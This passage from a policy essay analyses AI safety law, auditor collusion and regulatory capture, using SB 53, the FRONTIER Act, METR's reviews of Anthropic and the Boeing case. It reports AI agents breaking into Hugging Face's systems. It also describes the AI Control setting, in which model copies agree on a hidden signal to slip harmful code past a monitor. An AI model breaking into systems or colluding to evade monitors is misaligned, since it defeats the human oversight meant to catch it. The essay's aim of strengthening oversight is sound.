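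SB 53 offers much less protection if the developer lies about what happened. The developer judges whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, and the definition leaves a lot open to interpretation. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without injuring anyone. That attack might have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether they did.

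The deadline is also open to argument, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's staff took about two months to understand what they had noticed, so two honest people could set deadlines about two months apart.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law omits the audits, so no auditor routinely looks for incidents that a developer has failed to report.

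If the Office of Emergency Services ignores a report, nothing further happens. Outsiders might not notice, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. The law therefore depends on the developer to recognise an incident and on one state office to respond.

### Testing the FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The FRONTIER Act would connect an outside finding to a halt. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version in July 2026, and it went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The revision keeps a power to block dangerous models and no longer overrides stronger state laws. But Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

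Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how the July version would work:

1. A very large developer hires a licensed verifier, an outside organisation that assesses its safety measures continuously and can see unredacted records at any time.
2. If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
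3. The Secretary may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

| Party | If it refuses | If it lies | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defying an order brings fines of up to $10 million a day, and prosecution if the defiance is wilful | The verifier can inspect the records, but the developer writes most of them | The verifier loses its main source of evidence |
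| Verifier | The Secretary can act without a referral | Misrepresentation is illegal, but the Secretary may not find out | The developer must hire another, and nobody makes referrals until it does |
| Commerce Secretary | No order follows | The developer can challenge a groundless order, but nobody can compel a justified one | Existing orders expire |

The developer's row is fairly strong, mainly because of the threat of prosecution. The bill counts a developer as very large only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over 36 months, or about $9 million a day. A fine of $10 million a day would roughly double daily costs for a developer at that threshold, and a company close to a valuable breakthrough might be willing to pay it.

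The Secretary alone can keep the provision from working, because a referral goes to the Secretary only "for consideration" and no other federal official may restrict a model on these grounds. Congress would receive a copy of every order, but if the Secretary ignored a referral, there would be no order to send. State attorneys general could opt in to receive some reports and referrals, so one of them might notice that the Secretary had not acted, but they could not impose the halt themselves. The advice the Secretary receives may not be independent either, since PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at Commerce's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to the White House.

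A halt order ends on its expiry date unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding, and this is the only automatic step in the procedure. The compute threshold can likewise only be loosened. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the regulator may raise it above 10²⁶ operations but can't lower it. Yet the regulator must also consider advances in algorithms, which would usually justify a lower threshold.

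*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". Congress could make that enforcement power harder to leave unused by having a referral suspend the affected work for 14 days unless the Secretary published reasons for lifting the suspension. The Secretary could still reject the verifier's finding, as the federal agency in *Consumers' Research* could reject private projections. A court might still object, because halting a company's work is much more serious than setting a telephone subsidy.

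### The argument over arbitrary shutdowns

AI companies worry that an official could use a power to halt against a company the government dislikes. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would make this difficult. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

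The department would then have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Either the department or the court could therefore prevent a halt, even just by acting slowly.

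The threshold adds to the difficulty. Anthropic's draft bill requires only an imminent risk of 50 deaths, though the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* could suggest that people must die first. The July FRONTIER Act uses much the same figures. They are a poor trip level because no test measures whether a model is about to kill 50 people. Somebody has to estimate the risk, and a developer's lawyers can dispute the estimate.

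Anthropic described the draft to Politico as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Hashim attributes the draft's caution to the company's experience of being targeted by "a capricious executive branch", and says its provisions on security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's. But he argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, partly because state courts and legislatures could no longer suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it alone. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators who certify themselves to compete on price and leniency. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state powers.

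Supporters of stronger laws distrust the companies more than the government. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter from a coalition of advocacy groups asking the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Rep. Sara Jacobs makes a similar case for the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying that "no industry gets to police itself". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, however, reports that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI out of concern that too many rules would slow its development.

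The fear of arbitrary shutdowns is reasonable, but it doesn't justify requiring a court's permission first. A cyberattack could be over before the court had read the application, and the hearing can come afterwards, as it does for dangerous mines. The July FRONTIER Act protects developers better and loses less time. It requires the Secretary to state the conditions for lifting an order and then defend the order at a hearing. This is close to the "fair and clearly defined procedure" that ARI wants for restricting a model.

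An automatic halt at a registered test score would address the same fear more directly. Every developer would know the trip level before training began, so an official could not use the halt against a company the government disliked or spare one it favoured. In return, developers would have to accept some false trips. Legislators would also need tests reliable enough to write into law, and the incident reports now being filed under SB 53 could help show which tests predict real incidents.

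## Preventing collusion between developer, monitor and auditor

Many of these laws and bills rely on an outside auditor to report what the developer would rather hide. Larkfield's agreement does too, and Larkfield pays both its auditor and its monitor. If the auditor discovers that Larkfield has been sending false compute counts, it can report them and trigger a halt, or say nothing and keep Larkfield as a customer. Economists have modelled this choice since the 1980s, and a large experiment in India tested several ways to change it.

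### When silence is worth buying

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled an organisation with a principal who wants work done, an agent who does it and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job was easier than it looked, which would let the principal pay the agent less. The supervisor can't forge this proof but can hide it, so the agent has a reason to offer a share of the extra pay in return for silence. Tirole found that the principal does best by making an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as anything the agent could offer.

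*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée, 1993) considers a company whose owners can use two auditors. The internal auditor is cheap but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is honest but expensive. The owners don't need the external auditor every time, because occasional random audits can keep the internal auditor honest.

Collusion over an AI tripwire is profitable when the developer gains more from silence than the overseers would demand for taking the risk. Suppose a halt would cost Larkfield, a developer, $500 million. If its auditor hides the problem, there is a 20% chance that someone finds out, which would cost the auditor $50 million in fines and lost business. The auditor's expected loss is 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million, so an auditor who cares only about money would accept any bribe above that. Larkfield could offer several times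 as much and still spend far less than the halt would cost.

| Arrangement | Price of silence | A $20 million pause | A $500 million halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | $10 million | Worth hiding | Worth hiding |
| Three auditors, any of whom can raise the alarm | $30 million | Not worth hiding | Worth hiding |
| Three auditors, two of whom must agree | $20 million | No gain either way | Worth hiding |
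| Three auditors, where exposing one exposes all | $73 million | Not worth hiding | Worth hiding |
| One auditor, with an honest team repeating half its audits | $30 million | Not worth hiding | Worth hiding |

Hiring three auditors raises the total bribe to only $30 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of a halt but enough to protect a short pause that costs Larkfield $20 million. If two of the three must agree before the alarm counts, Larkfield has to bribe only two. In the fourth row, each auditor has a separate 20% chance of exposure, so the chance that at least one deal is exposed is 49%, and each auditor demands about $24 million. The last row assumes that repeating a false audit always reveals that it was false, which raises the chance of exposure to 60%.

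This seems to favour staged consequences, because Larkfield has little to gain from hiding an alarm that only causes a pause, though it will also consider the chance that the pause leads to a halt. With three auditors, hiding the first alarm becomes worthwhile again once that chance exceeds 2%. In the earlier example, about 18% of trips were real. If each of those led to a halt, hiding an alarm would save Larkfield $110 million on average. Staging therefore removes the motive to hide alarms that the developer expects to prove false, but does much less to reduce the motive to hide those it knows are real.

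Protecting a full halt takes much larger penalties or rewards. Suppose the law fined Larkfield $1 billion for suppressing a trip and gave 10% of the fine to the first person who proved it. A 20% chance of paying the fine would reduce Larkfield's gain from silence to $300 million. Each auditor would also give up a possible $100 million reward, so bribing all three would cost at least $330 million, more than Larkfield would gain by hiding the halt. A 20% chance of SB 53's maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, would reduce Larkfield's gain by only $200,000.

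Rewards that large might tempt an auditor to invent a violation. The supervisor in Tirole's model couldn't forge evidence, but someone with access to Larkfield's computers might be able to. Before anyone collects a reward, the evidence should match records that the auditor doesn't control, such as the cloud provider's.

The auditor may have a reason to keep quiet even if the developer never offers a bribe. If it makes $4 million a year in profit from Larkfield and expects to keep the contract for five more years, an honest report could cost it $20 million, twice its expected loss from staying silent. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it approved, and more than half of that was for work other than auditing. The scandal destroyed Andersen, so the firm lost far more than it had earned. A severe penalty deters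 an auditor only if the people who handle the account expect to suffer it themselves.

### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported the results to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

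Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

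1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles such as soot, while independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 28%, with the largest reductions at the plants that polluted most.

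Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully at plants in the new system but kept understating pollution at the others, so the problem was mainly the terms they worked under.

This is the best evidence available on auditor collusion, but it has two limits when applied to AI. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so nobody knows which had the largest effect. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading a week later, but two competent teams can disagree about what a model can do.

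### Fees, access and future work

METR, the research group that helped investigate OpenAI's agents, takes no payment from Anthropic for assessing it, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied only free use of its models for an assessment that ran from August to October 2026. But METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see most of the information that matters.

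METR's October review shows how much that access can change an auditor's conclusions. Anthropic concluded in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 15, but thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

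The non-public version of the report included examples of worrying behaviour by Anthropic's models and described how its monitoring had responded. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that these examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were more likely. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, even if every sentence in it was true.

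Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Anthropic had more influence over the wording of an earlier evaluation. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

The terms have since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to 春夏冬, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can still remove information in certain categories, such as trade secrets, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR is allowed to tell the public what level of access it received.

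That right proved useful in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details might help its rivals move faster. The concern is legitimate, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check the evidence behind it.

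The evidence concerned one of Anthropic's own trip levels, a doubling of the rate at which AI improves. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A developer can report a figure like 1.97 as "not yet" two without colluding with anyone, but a friendly auditor could easily let that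 description pass.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

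METR seems willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May, it said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, though it later updated the review to reflect planned changes (METR, 2026). But published criticism doesn't show what an evaluator has decided to leave out. The objection about revocable authority is the stronger of the two, because it would apply even if METR's staff had never met anyone from Anthropic. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a damaging report has much the same reason for caution as one that expects to lose its fees.

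Other evaluators do depend on Anthropic for money. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, directly for its evaluations, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture has a reputation to protect but also a reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic itself thinks evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they evaluate. In the long run, it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or government, but neither source exists yet.

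### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on what employees are willing to tell it. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It gave few details but insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

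The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

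The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an auditor. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell METR, and METR may never learn what they withhold.

SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they report to a private evaluator. An audit agreement can fill some of this gap by listing what employees may share with the auditor. Larkfield's agreement should also require the company to send the regulator its reasons if it dismisses anyone who spoke to the auditor in the past year. Larkfield could still dismiss someone for a real leak, but it would have to show evidence.

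### When one AI audits another

AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so auditors increasingly use AI to read it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity for cases in which a model had broken into real systems. This AI-based search missed some records of models with internet access, and Anthropic discovered the omission only while collecting material for METR. The missed records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed, in which a first scan of 481 million records flagged 9.2 million and Claude then reviewed those. The larger search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

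That result is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models. If they share a blind spot, the reviewer could miss the same kind of behaviour every time. Finding the four known incidents again does little to rule out others that Claude can't recognise. Anthropic's August risk report also included Claude's review of the company's assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it shouldn't count as independent.

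The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents had related problems. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the investigation used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. These agents repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, so better analysis alone would not have revealed them at first.

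These examples involve mistakes, but copies of a model might also cooperate deliberately. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2024) studied a setting in which one copy of an untrusted model checks computer code written by another. The copies could agree on a hidden signal that means "let this through". One defence was to mix in code that the researchers knew to be harmful. They can catch a monitor that approves this code, so the monitor can't safely approve its partner's harmful code unless it can tell the two apart.

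Larkfield's auditor could use a similar defence, with an outside team writing test cases that Larkfield's model has never seen. The auditor should also use a model from another developer and have people read a random sample of the records that model cleared. Models from different developers often learn from similar data, so some risk of a common-cause failure would remain.

### Comparing the remedies

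| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer can't pick a lenient auditor or replace a strict one | Few groups have the skills, and each would learn several developers' secrets |
| Pooled fees | An auditor's pay doesn't depend on the company it is auditing | Someone has to run the fund |
| Back-checks | A false report is more likely to come out | Two honest teams may get different results |
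| Rotation | A close relationship has an end date | New auditors need time to understand the company |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Anyone who knows about a deal has less to lose by exposing it | Someone first has to see the evidence |
| Higher assurance levels | The developer can hide less from the auditor | A corrupt auditor can still hide what it finds |

Random assignment of auditors and pooled fees work best together. If Larkfield can't choose its auditor but still pays the fees, it can influence the auditor by paying late or offering extra work. If a fund pays but Larkfield chooses, auditors will compete to please it. Holding the lottery shortly before each audit would also make bribery harder, because Larkfield wouldn't know in advance which auditor to approach.

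Gujarat had enough plants and auditors for a lottery that assigned auditors to plants to work well. Frontier AI has only a few developers and a small number of qualified evaluators, so a developer could get to know all of them. Random assignment also spreads developers' secrets more widely. 春夏冬 notes that Anthropic normally withholds details of its models' internal structure from METR, partly because evaluators also work with other companies. A lottery might make developers withhold even more.

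Rotation alone is probably the weakest of these remedies. Gujarat already limited how many years in a row an auditor could serve the same plant, and false reports were still common. An auditor that leaves Larkfield after three years still wants its next customer to know it was easy to work with.

The evidence for whistleblower rewards is better. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where the law often lets whistleblowers keep a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases. In industries without such rewards, the figure was 14%. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. It suggests that a developer reporting a false compute count would have to worry about its own engineers, dozens of whom may know about it, as well as its auditors.

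Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, approach the problem from the other end, by asking how easily a developer could deceive an honest auditor. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses particular systems.
- Level 2 gives the auditor more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company.
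- Level 3 has the auditor take still less on trust. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.
- Level 4, also out of reach for now, would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

They recommend Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 1 is too low for a tripwire, because a developer that controls the information can decide whether the tripwire goes off. But even a Level 4 audit is useless if the auditor won't report what it finds.

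Brundage and colleagues therefore propose separate rules on independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting. Standard contracts would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. A new body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing, but these rules would also restrict them.

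Larkfield can adopt most of this. It pays into a fund shared with other developers, and the fund pays fixed fees to the monitor and the auditor. A lottery chooses each quarter's auditor from four approved groups, and an independent team repeats half the audits without notice. These steps wouldn't stop a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on collusion, so the agreement also needs a large reward for anyone who proves a cover-up.

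### California's auditor laws

The drafts of California's two new laws on AI auditors dealt with only some of this. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required anyone conducting an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency first. The agency would publish a register, keep copies of certain reports and take public complaints about misconduct. Auditors couldn't knowingly misrepresent their findings or stop their own employees from reporting violations to the authorities. These rules would make false reports riskier for auditors and help potential whistleblowers. But the draft contained no lottery, pooled fund or routine back-checks, so a developer could still choose and pay its auditor.

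SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies, approved by the state attorney general, to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have a reason to compete for their business. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a bad certifier, but only after noticing the problem. The legislature amended SB 813 before it became law, so anyone relying on it should check the signed text for who chooses the auditor, who pays it, who repeats its work and what happens to employees who speak up.

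BSA, a trade group for software companies, has long argued that mandatory outside audits of AI are premature because the field has no agreed standards or established profession of auditors. It prefers that companies assess their own systems. Software companies also worry that auditors could expose trade secrets or create security risks.

The objection about standards is partly right. Cotra (2026), who takes the danger from AI very seriously, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science is ready for it. Without a common method, back-checks can't easily distinguish a dishonest auditor from one who reasonably disagrees.

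Auditors can already check many of the facts that a tripwire needs, such as whether a compute count matches the cloud provider's records or whether the developer ran a test on the date it claimed. Choosing auditors by lottery and paying them from a pooled fund doesn't require a finished science of AI risk. Secrecy is a good reason to let auditors inspect sensitive material only on the developer's premises, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose the auditor.

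A lottery and a fund would also need someone to approve the auditors, draw the names and pay the fees. If a state agency does this, a developer that can no longer influence its auditor will have a reason to influence the agency.

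## Guarding against capture of the regulator

Companies and political interests would have good reason to influence an agency that approves auditors and pays their fees. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator puts the interests of the companies it regulates, or some other private or political interest, ahead of its mandate. This can happen without bribery. Officials who rely on Larkfield's engineers to explain what a test score means might gradually come to see the risks as the engineers do. Under the draft clause, the regulator can't block a halt by doing nothing, but it can still set too loose a cap on trip levels, send weak inspectors or refuse a reset for political reasons.

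### Five routes to capture

| Route | Part of the tripwire it weakens | What it could look like at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on industry for information and staff | Signal | The regulator adopts a hacking test that Larkfield designed |
| Lobbying over trip levels | Decision rule | The regulator lets developers register a score of 70% instead of 50% |
| Budget pressure | Signal and record | The regulator can't afford to repeat tests or read the log |
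| Delegation of checks to the developer | Signal and record | Larkfield's staff carry out the inspector's test |
| Political direction from above | Consequence and reset | A minister tells the regulator whether to refuse a reset |

Dependence on industry is especially hard to avoid in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the large technology companies for expertise, and that those companies have interests of their own. This description fits frontier models well. A tight budget makes the dependence worse. One expert told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, that some government jobs have no public funding or need outside money, and that companies can help fill the gap.

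Lobbying over trip levels is attractive because one success affects every later training run. Another expert described industry attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. Fixing Larkfield's trip level before each run doesn't prevent this, because Larkfield can lobby between runs. If a looser trip level took effect only after a year, a company whose next model was close to the old level would gain much less from the change.

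### Evidence of influence on AI policy

Wei, then a fellow at RAND, and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but to nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and selective release of information in nine.

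Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, but most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The main strength of interviewing them is that they can describe private meetings that leave no public record. Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 interviews, but that count doesn't measure how often it changed a law.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for capture in 100 news articles, using the researchers' own list of 27 mechanisms, from bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles with each other because they concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms, spread across 89 of the 100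 articles.

Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected but in only 3% of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, in which people move between government and the industry it regulates, appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Six of the ten revolving-door cases were in the United States, three in the United Kingdom and one in France. In four of the ten, an official held a stake in a company while in office.

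The labels also involved a lot of judgement. Two people labelled each article separately. Before discussing their choices, they agreed completely on 21 articles and chose no mechanism in common on 35. One mechanism, "playing victim", means complaining publicly about unfair rules, but a company that complains may sometimes be right.

Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs, what causes it or how it affects regulation, but they still want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The counts alone can't support that, because a weak rule might have been just as weak without any lobbying. Wei and colleagues define capture as policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest, and neither study traces a particular rule from industry influence to public harm. The evidence justifies cheap precautions, such as publishing every meeting about trip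 levels, but expensive ones, such as a second regulator, need a stronger case.

### How Boeing checked its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators identified new flight-control software, MCAS, as a contributor to both crashes.

The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether a design meets its rules. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. A whistleblower who worked on General Electric engines told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to test the engines for the FAA while also preparing them to pass.

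Democratic staff on the House Transportation Committee spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX, receiving about 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen official interviews. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed the plane's two fatal crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. In several cases, Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to give it important safety information, according to AirInsight, an aviation news site. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

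The concern was bipartisan. Under a Republican chairman, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots when the agency was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) gave an explanation that depends less on capture. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Communication was poor, and the FAA's guidance was poorly suited to new technology in an old model of aircraft. The OIG also found that nothing ensured that the Boeing staff acting for the FAA were independent enough.

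These accounts are compatible, since a regulator can be both ignorant and too deferential, but they call for different remedies. An ignorant regulator needs engineers of its own. But if managers overrule those engineers to please the company, hiring more engineers won't help, so someone outside the agency has to see what the engineers wrote. Investigators studied this case because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often delegated checks work well.

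The FAA has since found a better way to decide how much to delegate. It took over the final safety checks on each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019, and on each 787 in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks doing the checks. In July 2026, the agency decided to return the work to Boeing because both had been reaching similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA's administrator said its inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in manufacturing.

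Comparing results is much better than relying on trust, but Boeing knew which weeks it was doing the checks and that the FAA was comparing the results. Final checks on finished planes might also miss a design flaw like MCAS. Larkfield's regulator could let the company run routine tests and then repeat some itself, choosing which ones only after Larkfield has submitted its results. The regulator shouldn't delegate the inspector's test that triggers a halt.

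Some AI proposals would delegate checks to private verifiers chosen by developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to the conflict of interest and suggests compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money by underestimating it. Insurers would then have good reason to look closely at the risk of ordinary accidents. The incentive is weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than the insurer owns, because the insurer can't lose more than that.

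### The government as an interested party

The US government buys AI from the companies it evaluates. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, point out that the government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025. The same year, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. The executive branch also grants export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Every institution now able to evaluate frontier models for the government belongs to that branch.

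Dillingham and colleagues worry mainly about secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests. Government evaluators have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign power, but little reason to look for loyalty to the officials they work for. Those officials may not have to ask for it. Another article from FAI argues that a company whose government business depends on an evaluation will anticipate what the evaluator wants. If so, there may be no improper order for an investigator to find.

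In *External oversight and mandatory requirements for public sector digital technology adoption*, Sanchez-Graells similarly argues that in public purchasing in general, the officials who buy digital technology are the wrong people to regulate it. He proposes a separate outside overseer.

A federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated the company a supply chain risk, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The dispute raised questions about which military uses of AI a developer may refuse to allow. The injunction is temporary and doesn't settle who was right, but other developers now have a reason to wonder what they might lose by disagreeing with the government.

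### Refusing to trip and tripping to punish

A captured regulator could let a dangerous model continue because the government wants to use it. It could also halt a safe one to punish a company that turned down a contract, or to help a rival. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens established interests in education, health care, finance, law and the media, and that these, as well as AI developers, could capture a central regulator. Those interests might want more halts than safety requires.

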